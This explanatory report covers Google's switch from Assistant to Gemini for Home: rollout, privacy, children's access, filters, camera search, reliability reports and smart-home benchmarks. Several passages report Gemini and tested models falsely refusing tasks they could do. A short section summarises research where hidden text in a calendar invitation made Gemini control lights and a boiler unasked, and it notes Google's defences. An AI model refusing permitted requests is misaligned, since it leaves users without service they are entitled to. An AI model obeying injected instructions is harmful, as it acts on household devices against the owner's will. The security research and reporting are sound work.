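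Google has answered only in general terms. In August it wrote on its help page that other languages and countries "will have their own access over time". After the November announcement, Faisal reported on Paktechstan, a small technology news site, that Google was expanding to more countries "over the coming months". This is slightly firmer because it suggests that some countries will be added before the deadline, but it is a paraphrase and includes no country, language or date.

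Faisal also reported Google's assurance that every device it supports today will keep working through the change. That assurance is less useful to people whose country or language Gemini for Home doesn't cover. The owner of a Nest Mini in Seoul, for example, has a supported device but lives outside the 20 countries and may speak only Korean.

If Gemini for Home does not reach a country by 2 August, Google would have to keep Assistant running there or leave people with speakers that no longer respond to their voices, though these could probably still play music from a phone. Google has promised more updates before the deadline, according to Schenck, but had not said by early December which it would do.

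## Privacy, children and security in a shared home

The person who switches a home to Gemini accepts Google's disclosures on behalf of everyone else in it and any future users. Google tells that person to discuss the disclosures with the rest of the household, "including kids and guests", but does not ask anyone else to accept them.

When someone has set up Voice Match, their requests go into their own Google account, and they have to review the privacy settings there themselves. One partner therefore cannot switch off storage of the other's requests.

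### What Google stores

Google saves transcripts of what people ask and what Gemini answers. It keeps audio recordings only if the user has turned on a separate setting that shares them to improve Google's services. It also collects the names of rooms, devices and household members, the state of each device, the home's automations and general location, and anything people have asked Google Home to remember.

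The transcripts go into Home History, which people can open from the Home app or Google's My Activity website. They can delete a single request, a day, a chosen period or everything, according to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. By default, Google deletes entries after 18 months, but users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn off automatic deletion.

Switching Home History off does not remove old entries unless the user also deletes them. Google still keeps new activity for up to 24 hours, which it says it needs to provide the service, keep it secure and process feedback.

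The defaults depend on who is speaking. The age of consent in the table varies by country.

| Speaker | Home History | How long Google keeps transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult with Voice Match | On by default | 18 months by default |
| Teenager above the age of consent | Off by default | Up to 24 hours |
| Child below the age of consent | Locked off | Up to 24 hours |
| Guest whom the assistant does not recognise | Not available | "Temporarily" |

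### Training and human review

When Home History is on, Google uses the activity to develop its services, including to train generative AI models. Google says it doesn't use personal data to train generative models "outside of Google Home". That should rule out training the general Gemini chatbot on a family's shopping lists, but Google could still use them to train the models behind Gemini for Home.

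The promise is also limited to generative models, so it does not apply to a hotword detector, for example. And it covers only "personal data", which Google does not define in the statement. If Google removed the identifying details from a transcript, it might no longer count the text as personal.

Google's wording elsewhere is less consistent. In the disclosures that households accept, Google says its uses of the data include the generative models "powering Gemini for Home services". Another part of its Privacy Hub has a looser limit, referring to models "powering our services". Someone who wants to avoid this uncertainty can turn Home History off, since Google does not list training among its uses for the 24-hour copy. Feedback is an exception, because Google uses ratings and comments to improve the product.

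Human reviewers may also read some interactions. Google says it takes steps to remove identifying details, and that reviewers do not get audio, video or personally identifiable information without separate consent. Camera owners, for example, can choose to share clips for product improvement and AI training. No separate consent applies to transcripts, and Google warns people not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

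Google may use the text of Assistant requests to personalise ads, but it says it does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads. But if someone asks Gemini to play a song, the music service's own terms apply to the data it receives from the request.

### Guests

A guest can use the speaker without having an account or seeing the disclosures. Google says it does not train AI models on the recordings or transcripts of guests it cannot identify, and that it stores the transcripts to fix technical problems.

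It is less clear who can read guests' requests. Google warns on its page about guests that requests from an unrecognised voice may go into the owner's account, where the owner can view them, but its Privacy Hub says that Home History is unavailable for guests. Both can be true if the requests stay in the owner's account for only the 24 hours that apply when Home History is off, but Google does not explain this. A babysitter who asks the speaker about a medical symptom should assume that the owner can read the question.

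Guests can avoid this by saying "Hey Google, turn on Guest Mode". Google then automatically deletes voice activity from the owner's account, and the assistant stops giving personal results such as calendar entries. Anyone in the room can also turn Guest Mode off by voice.

Owners worry that guests will hear their private information. Voice Match reduces this risk, but Google acknowledges that the feature can mistake one person's voice for another's and answer the wrong person. Owners can turn off personal results on individual devices, for example in the kitchen but not in the bedroom.

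### Accidental recordings and the 2020 study

A sound like "Hey Google" can wake a speaker by mistake, and the device then sends the speech that follows to Google's servers as if it were a request.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, measured how often such mistakes happened on 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers. The Google speaker was a Home Mini running Assistant. The researchers placed the speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and attached a light sensor to each speaker's indicator light. They then played 24-hour samples of television series, news and other speech, each twice.

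When a light came on, they replayed the ten seconds around that moment ten times to confirm that the sound had woken the device. Two reviewers then checked that nobody had said the hotword or a related word. The table shows how many accidental triggers remained for four of the assistants.

| Audio | Length of samples | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television series | 120 hours | 3 | 2 | 31 | 94 |
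| News | 96 hours | 2 | 4 | 22 | 44 |
| Speech collections | 72 hours | 11 | 2 | 46 | 59 |
| Dinner parties | 24 hours | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 312 hours | 23 | 9 | 100 | 198 |

In their discussion, the researchers give Google's count as 16, excluding the dinner parties. With or without the dinner parties, Google's speaker was among the most robust of those listening for English.

The dinner party recordings matter more than their share of the hours suggests because they captured groups talking in real homes. They triggered Google seven times in one day of audio, compared with three times in five days of television. Alexa showed the opposite pattern. The counts are small, but tests that use only television may underestimate how often family conversation triggered a Google speaker.

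About three quarters of the accidental triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers activated them again in at least four of ten replays. Many were phrases that resembled the hotword, such as "OK, cool" for "OK Google".

Google and the other large manufacturers ran a second check on their servers. For several hotwords, that check also failed to reject about half of the accidental triggers. An Amazon Echo had already uploaded one or two seconds of speech by the time the servers rejected a trigger, and it could upload ten seconds or more if the trigger passed both checks.

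Except for a Xiaomi model, the speakers appeared to send sound only while their indicator lights were on, so people could at least see when this was happening.

The study came out five years before Gemini for Home, so its counts describe older software, not today's speakers. In the notes that Droid Life reproduced, Google gave no figures for its June 2026 reduction in accidental triggers.

### What the open microphone adds

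Continued Conversation creates another way to record people by mistake, because the device accepts speech without the hotword for about ten seconds after each reply. In a household that makes 20 requests a day, each followed by the full ten seconds, that adds up to 200 seconds a day.

Much of that time would be silence, but it comes just when people are likely to talk. Someone who hears that it will rain tomorrow may ask a partner whether to cancel a trip. The two kinds of mistake can also combine. If a television wakes the speaker and Gemini answers, the microphone can open again after the answer.

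Software that ignores side talk prevents unwanted replies, but the speech may still leave the home. Google has not disclosed whether this software runs on the speaker or on Google's servers, or whether the company keeps the speech that the software ignores. Google tells owners to make sure others in the home know the microphone stays on, and the same advice applies to Gemini Live.

### When children could use it

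Google's 2026 announcements about children are hard to reconcile. On 31 March, in notes that Droid Life reproduced, Google announced that children with supervised Google accounts could use Gemini for Home. Thurrott quoted Kattukaran saying the same. The 7 April announcement, published by 9to5Google, again included support for supervised accounts, and on 13 April Google described parental controls for them.

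On 27 May, however, Google wrote that Family Link child accounts were "not yet supported" and that a home with one could not opt in. On 23 June, it announced that the assistant was available to children in all supported countries and languages, and repeated its March examples of help with spelling and a new joke.

The different account names do not resolve this, because parents use Family Link to manage supervised accounts. More likely, the spring announcements applied only to some homes. Families that had already switched may have been able to add a child, while homes that already had a child's account could not yet join. The June reference to all countries and languages also suggests that support was narrower before.

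Google may instead have introduced the feature in March and then suspended it. The item about children has since disappeared from Google's copy of the March notes. Its removal is weak evidence of a suspension, because the line about the Mexican launch disappeared too, and that launch went ahead.

The restriction seems to have been lifted by August, when Google's advice for people who could not get access still ruled out Workspace accounts but did not mention child accounts. So families with Family Link accounts had probably been able to join since late June.

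Google tells parents that after a home upgrades, "your child now has access to Gemini", and does not separately ask their permission. In the separate Gemini app, parents can turn a young child's access on or off through Family Link. On a shared speaker, the child gets Gemini along with everyone else, and a parent who objects has to use the controls in the Home app.

### Filters and parental controls

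Households can choose how cautious Gemini is about violence, explicit content and other sensitive topics. Google's *Filter Gemini for Home voice assistant responses* describes three settings, with the middle one as the default.

| Setting | Child with Voice Match | Guest or anyone without Voice Match | Adult with Voice Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all responses | Filtered | Unfiltered | Unfiltered |
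| Filter responses for guests | Filtered | Filtered | Unfiltered |
| Filter responses for everyone | Filtered | Filtered | Filtered |

The filter depends on recognising the speaker's voice. If parents choose "Allow all responses", a ten-year-old friend staying the night can get unfiltered answers, while their own child, who has Voice Match, gets filtered ones. The default setting prevents this by treating every unknown voice as a guest. But if Voice Match mistakes a teenager for a parent, the teenager can still get unfiltered answers unless filtering is on for everyone.

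Google warns in its instructions for Assistant that children can also remove their own Voice Match, which may give them access to restricted content. If Gemini for Home works the same way, a child who did this would be treated as a guest and still get filtered answers under the default setting, but not if the parents had allowed all responses. Google advises families of more than six to set up Voice Match first for the children who need specific controls.

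Filters can also block too much. Until an update on 11 May 2026, they could stop adults from getting cocktail recipes. Engadget's *Gemini for Google Home will no longer freak out* reported that Google had changed its safeguards so that adults would no longer face limits meant for younger users. Adults who still could not get a margarita recipe had to check their filter and parental settings.

Besides controlling the content of answers, parents can limit screen time, pause access to a device or schedule quiet periods. They can apply these limits to supervised accounts and guests or to the whole home. The controls work properly only if each child is a member of the home in Google's app.

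Google says its filters "aren't perfect" and tells parents to supervise children who use Gemini. It also asks parents to remind children that Gemini is an AI, not a person, and to tell them not to treat it as a friend or give it personal information.

### Searching the cameras by voice

Advanced plan subscribers in all supported countries have been able to search their Nest cameras' recordings by voice since June 2026. A speaker describes the events aloud, and a display can also show the clips.

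Household managers decide who may search past footage. They can limit searches to people with Voice Match or allow everyone to search, including guests and children. A separate setting keeps video results off the displays, so people only hear a description. Anyone within earshot can still hear the answers, and a wrong voice match could let someone search the footage whom the manager meant to exclude.

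The searches can be personal. Google's examples include "When did the nanny come home?" and "Where is my wife's car?" On 11 May, Google began answering such questions using facts people had saved in the app. If an owner has saved the nanny's name as Alice, Gemini can look for a face the owner has labelled Alice.

From 23 June, face recognition for Advanced subscribers could also use clothing to identify people whose faces were not visible, and descriptions of clips began to include sounds such as footsteps. Both changes can make searches more accurate, but they make it easier for one member of a household to monitor the others or people who work in the home.

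Google leaves much of the responsibility for other people's privacy to the camera's owner. Depending on local law, owners may have to put up a notice about the camera or get visitors' consent before scanning their faces. A nanny may never have used the assistant, but her employer decides who can search for her in the camera's footage.

### Hidden instructions in calendar invitations

Outsiders can also send text to an assistant without entering the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate home devices, including lights and a boiler, without the owner asking.

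The researchers told Google before they published. Google responded by adding defences, including better detection of suspicious instructions and more requests for user confirmation before Gemini acts.

The tests took place before Gemini for Home reached any speaker, so they do not show that the speakers were vulnerable. However, the new assistant has the same ability to read a user's calendar and control devices in the home.

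## Reliability in daily use: reviews and user reports

Most complaints about Gemini for Home are that it controls the wrong device, refuses requests it can carry out, plays the wrong music, or fails at something Google Assistant did well. Google has announced fixes for all of these problems but rarely gives figures for how common a fault was or how much rarer it became. Evidence that the fixes worked or failed comes mainly from users, reviewers and Google's later release notes, which sometimes address the same fault again.

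### Controlling the wrong device

In the first months of early access, a general command could affect far more devices than the user intended. Google's 2 March update responded to feedback from that period, according to Thurrott. The update should limit "turn off the lights" to the current room.

Google worked on lights again on 31 March and on 20 August. TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* listed three voice fixes in the August update: light controls, Spotify requests and messages broadcast to other speakers. Google was therefore still repairing one of the assistant's most basic jobs in August, though this doesn't prove that the earlier fixes failed, because lights can go wrong in several ways.

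*Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) quotes a Reddit discussion in which a user with four Google Home Speakers and about 20 connected devices reported that they were all working well by November. One household's experience doesn't show how common mistakes are, although with 20 devices the assistant has many chances to pick the wrong one.

### Refusing tasks it can do

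Google has had to correct false refusals in several parts of the assistant. In November 2025, according to its notes, it reduced cases in which Gemini answered "I couldn't find any recent news". It reported fixing false refusals for lists in April 2026, but claimed only to have reduced those for music and lights in May.

Six months after the May fix, a reader quoted by Walker complained that Gemini now replied that it didn't have access when asked for half the things Google Home used to do. The reader was also writing about Gemini on a phone, so it is unclear how many of these refusals came from a speaker. Some refusals may have been accurate, in which case the problem is the missing function, but the user can't tell from the reply whether Gemini really lacks it.

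Gemini also responded when nobody had given it a command, saying that it had misunderstood. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that an update on 29 October was meant to fix this.

False refusals are hard to remove because an assistant that refuses too rarely will act on requests it should reject. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) measured both errors in small language models, using two home installations. The test had 77 requests that the system could carry out and 39 that it couldn't, such as requests for a device the home didn't have. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with about two billion parameters acted on two thirds of the impossible requests. A version twice that size took no action on 56 of the 77 possible requests, but it got 20 of the other 21 right.

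Google probably uses much larger models, so its error rates could be far lower. But if it makes Gemini more likely to act, it still has to check that Gemini doesn't also switch on the wrong device more often.

### Playing and stopping media

Google has announced media fixes throughout early access. The table leaves out those that earlier sections described.

| Date | Problem Google addressed |
|---|---|
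| 24 November 2025 | Gemini ignored YouTube Music as the user's default podcast service |
| 2 March 2026 | It did not reliably play newly released songs |
| 13 April 2026 | It chose the wrong artist, or responded poorly to "pause" |
| 27 May 2026 | Apple Music did not play, and Bluetooth pairing was unreliable |
| 20 August 2026 | It did not recognise some artists, songs and playlists in Spotify requests |
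| 25 November 2026 | A bug affected commands to stop playback |

Several of these faults have little to do with language. Google had to work with Apple to restore Apple Music, for example, and a better language model would not by itself fix pairing between speakers and phones.

Trouble stopping music is the clearest example of a recurring problem. Google improved the response to "pause" in April and fixed "stop" in October, yet Keverenge reported another fix for stopping playback in late November. The three updates may have dealt with different bugs, but the bugs would have looked much the same to users.

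### Losing what Assistant could do

Kattukaran's assurance at the US launch that Gemini supported all of Assistant's actions proved unreliable. Google did not list recurring alarms and snoozing as "Fixed" until 17 March, so some early users had spent up to four and a half months with an assistant that could miss a recurring alarm, such as one set for 7 a.m. on weekdays.

Routines took longer. Google made them easier to start by voice on 2 March, and on 28 April it tried to stop other smart home commands from interfering with them. In November, a reader quoted by Walker still complained that Gemini couldn't run a "good morning" routine and took a minute or more to set a reminder, often after being asked more than once. Another reader had started using automations instead of voice commands that used to work.

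Neither reader said when the failures last happened, so some could predate Google's latest fixes. But both described specific tasks that had worked with Assistant, which makes their comments more useful than general complaints that Gemini is worse.

On 30 September, Schoon (2026) reported in *Google Home update rolling out with better 'Find My Phone' voice commands* that Google had also improved the command for finding a lost phone. The next day, TechRadar's *New Google Home update comes with Find My Phone fixes* reported that some users thought Google still had a lot to do.

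Comparisons with Assistant also depend on which version people remember. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Steele. People who remember the 2023 version may blame Gemini for these earlier removals, while those who switched in late 2026 may be comparing Gemini with an Assistant that had already lost features.

Some Reddit users suspected that Google had made Assistant worse to get people to switch to Gemini. Steele wrote that Google had framed the 2024 cuts as a way to focus on quality, but that the 2025 cuts were aimed at moving devices to Gemini. Steele's account supports the claim that Google removed functions, but it doesn't show that Google deliberately made the remaining ones less reliable.

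### How opinion changed

In late 2025, Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions* reported that some users had found Gemini less helpful than Assistant from the start. The same complaint was common the following summer. When Google announced fixes in August, users criticised it for not addressing "missing and broken features", according to TechRadar. Morgan's *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (2026) also reported that people were still unhappy.

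Opinion had not clearly improved by October. In mid-October, Sattelberg (*Google Home update rolling out with improved Favorites*, 2026) described fixes for "a whole bunch of Gemini issues". On 30 October, Diaz (*Gemini acting funny?*, 2026) wrote that the assistant had not been working well recently. On 12 November, Keverenge still described simple tasks such as turning off the bedroom lights and setting a timer as "recurring headaches" across Google's smart home products.

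More favourable reports followed within two weeks. The Reddit discussion that Steele described began with a Nest Mini owner who had switched mainly to stop the notifications about Gemini. The owner expected Gemini to be horrible and had planned to set up a new home in the app to get Assistant back, but was impressed by how quickly the lights responded. Another user, who had switched a year earlier, wrote that a recent update had taken the devices "from unusable to usable". Brady Snyder of Android Authority also found that timers and lights worked much better.

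These users mostly praised speed, which fits Google's autumn updates. They said much less about whether Gemini chose the right device or ran a routine correctly, and others in the same discussion still complained of inconsistencies and mistakes. The first user's low expectations may also have made an ordinary experience seem impressive.

In December, Grush gave a more rounded account after switching a whole household with several older devices. The switch had a "rocky" start, but even the older Google speakers improved dramatically after the late November updates. Most of the connected devices kept working, including some generic ones. One cheap smart plug stopped working, and Grush did not determine whether Gemini or the plug's connection to Google was at fault.

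Grush advised owners of Google's own speakers to switch straight away and people with other brands to be more careful. His report is the strongest of the favourable ones because it covers a whole home and includes failures. However, it doesn't count how many commands worked, and it appeared only about a week after the updates he praised.

All these accounts are in English, so they don't show how well Gemini handles commands in Japanese or Danish. One of the angriest came from a reader in Australia, which was part of the April expansion. The reader, quoted by Walker, called Gemini "not fit for purpose" and accused Google of breaking consumer law, but did not name a particular fault.

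### What the polls can show

Walker's article included a poll asking readers whether they had noticed an improvement in Gemini for Home. The vote counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Answer | Share of 64 votes | Approximate votes |
|---|---|---|
| It has got better | 48% | 31 |
| It is as bad as ever | 27% | 17 |
| I have always been happy with it | 5% | 3 |
| I have not switched from Assistant | 20% | 13 |

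Among the 51 voters who had switched, about 61% thought Gemini had improved and a third thought it was as bad as ever. Only three had always been happy with it. An assistant that started out poor can improve and still fail often.

The 51 voters were readers who had opened an article about the end of Assistant and chosen to answer. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to take part, and no calculation can correct for that. Even a random sample of 51 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

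The 29-vote poll in Grush's article is even less useful for judging reliability because it asked about people's plans, and someone may leave Google over price or privacy even if every command works.

### HomeBench: testing possible and impossible commands

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same commands and counting the errors. None of the benchmarks described here tested Gemini for Home itself.

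For *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each and used a language model to write more than 170,000 commands. Some commands were impossible because they named a missing device or a function the device didn't have. The researchers gave each model they tested a description of the home and asked it to produce the correct actions or report an error. A command counted as a success only if the model got every part right.

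The 13 models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, several from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and two versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available models. Gemini was not among them. The table shows success rates for three of the models. For GPT-4o, it shows results with and without four worked examples in the instructions.

| Command | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | o3-mini, four examples | Gemma 2 27B, four examples |
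|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible action | 47% | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| One impossible action | 79% | 87% | 88% | 11% |
| Several possible actions | 14% | 46% | 58% | 48% |
| Several impossible actions | 0% | 62% | 64% | 1% |
| A mixture of both | 2% | 23% | 38% | 1% |
| All commands | 48% | 67% | 74% | 33% |

Gemma 2 handled valid single-action commands better than GPT-4o, but it nearly always tried to carry out impossible ones. A test with only valid commands would not have revealed this weakness.

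The low scores for mixed commands are partly due to length, since these commands contained about six actions on average and one mistake made the whole command count as a failure. When actions were scored individually, o3-mini scored about 86%. If each of six actions independently had an 86% chance of success, all six would succeed only about 40% of the time, which is close to o3-mini's actual result. An assistant that seems dependable with single commands can therefore fail often when people combine several.

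The researchers also found that in about 28% of GPT-4o's errors, the model rejected a valid command, much as Gemini for Home has done. In one case it refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. About a third of the errors were in formatting, such as unwanted quotation marks around a setting, which ordinary software could probably correct in a finished product. Some errors fell into more than one category.

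### Newer results, including Gemini

The models tested in HomeBench are now old. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, tested 13 newer ones on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In the more realistic of its two settings, the models had to look up the state of each device before acting. They failed a control task if they changed anything the user hadn't asked them to.

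Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 85.2%. It succeeded on 94% of simple commands, 84% of those that combined devices or conditions, and 92% of ambiguous requests, where it sometimes had to respond with a question. Its weakest result was 64% for setting up automations, such as turning on the hallway lights whenever a sensor detects movement. This result doesn't explain the complaints about "good morning" routines, which involve starting a routine that already exists.

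Gemini for Home may use a different version of the model than the one tested in the benchmark, which used written commands and working simulated devices. Real speakers also have to handle noise, misheard words and lost connections.

*MIST* (2026) tested models on spoken commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, chose the right kind of response about 67% of the time. In 72% of the examples, the correct response was something other than changing a device, such as asking for more information or rejecting the request, so the test especially penalized models that act too readily.

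The newest results come from *SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models on simulated homes, cars and phones. Its simulator models how devices affect a room over time, so setting an air conditioner to 22 degrees satisfies a request to cool the bedroom by ten o'clock only if the room reaches that temperature in time.

On the 1,281 home tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 86.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra with 81.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.2%. These scores can't be compared with those from SMH-Bench to measure progress, because the tasks and the rules for success differ.

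The researchers also varied the wording of the requests, using 314 separate tasks. When they replaced exact instructions with vague ones, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from about 81% to 45%. A vague instruction might ask for a lamp to be "a little dimmer" instead of setting its brightness to 20%.

The fall exaggerates the problem, because the researchers still scored answers against the original target. A model that dimmed the lamp to 30% would fail even if that satisfied the user. The accuracy of individual device settings fell less, by 23 points.

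Astra also lost marks for answering too much. It succeeded in only 4% of its attempts to list devices that met a condition, but 129 of its 132 failed attempts contained the correct list plus an extra answer. A listener might find such a reply wordy but would still get the right information.

Measurements from a product in daily use would be more direct evidence. *MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for a language model that interprets commands in Xiaomi's smart home app. The model raised accuracy, as judged by human reviewers, by 32% and reduced the user correction rate by 1.6%. These figures suggest that a large accuracy gain in a reviewed sample may lead to a much smaller drop in how often users have to step in.

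On 11 May, Google began showing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after most voice interactions on its smart displays. Google could use the ratings to check whether failures became rarer after each update, but it included no results from them in its notes over the following month.
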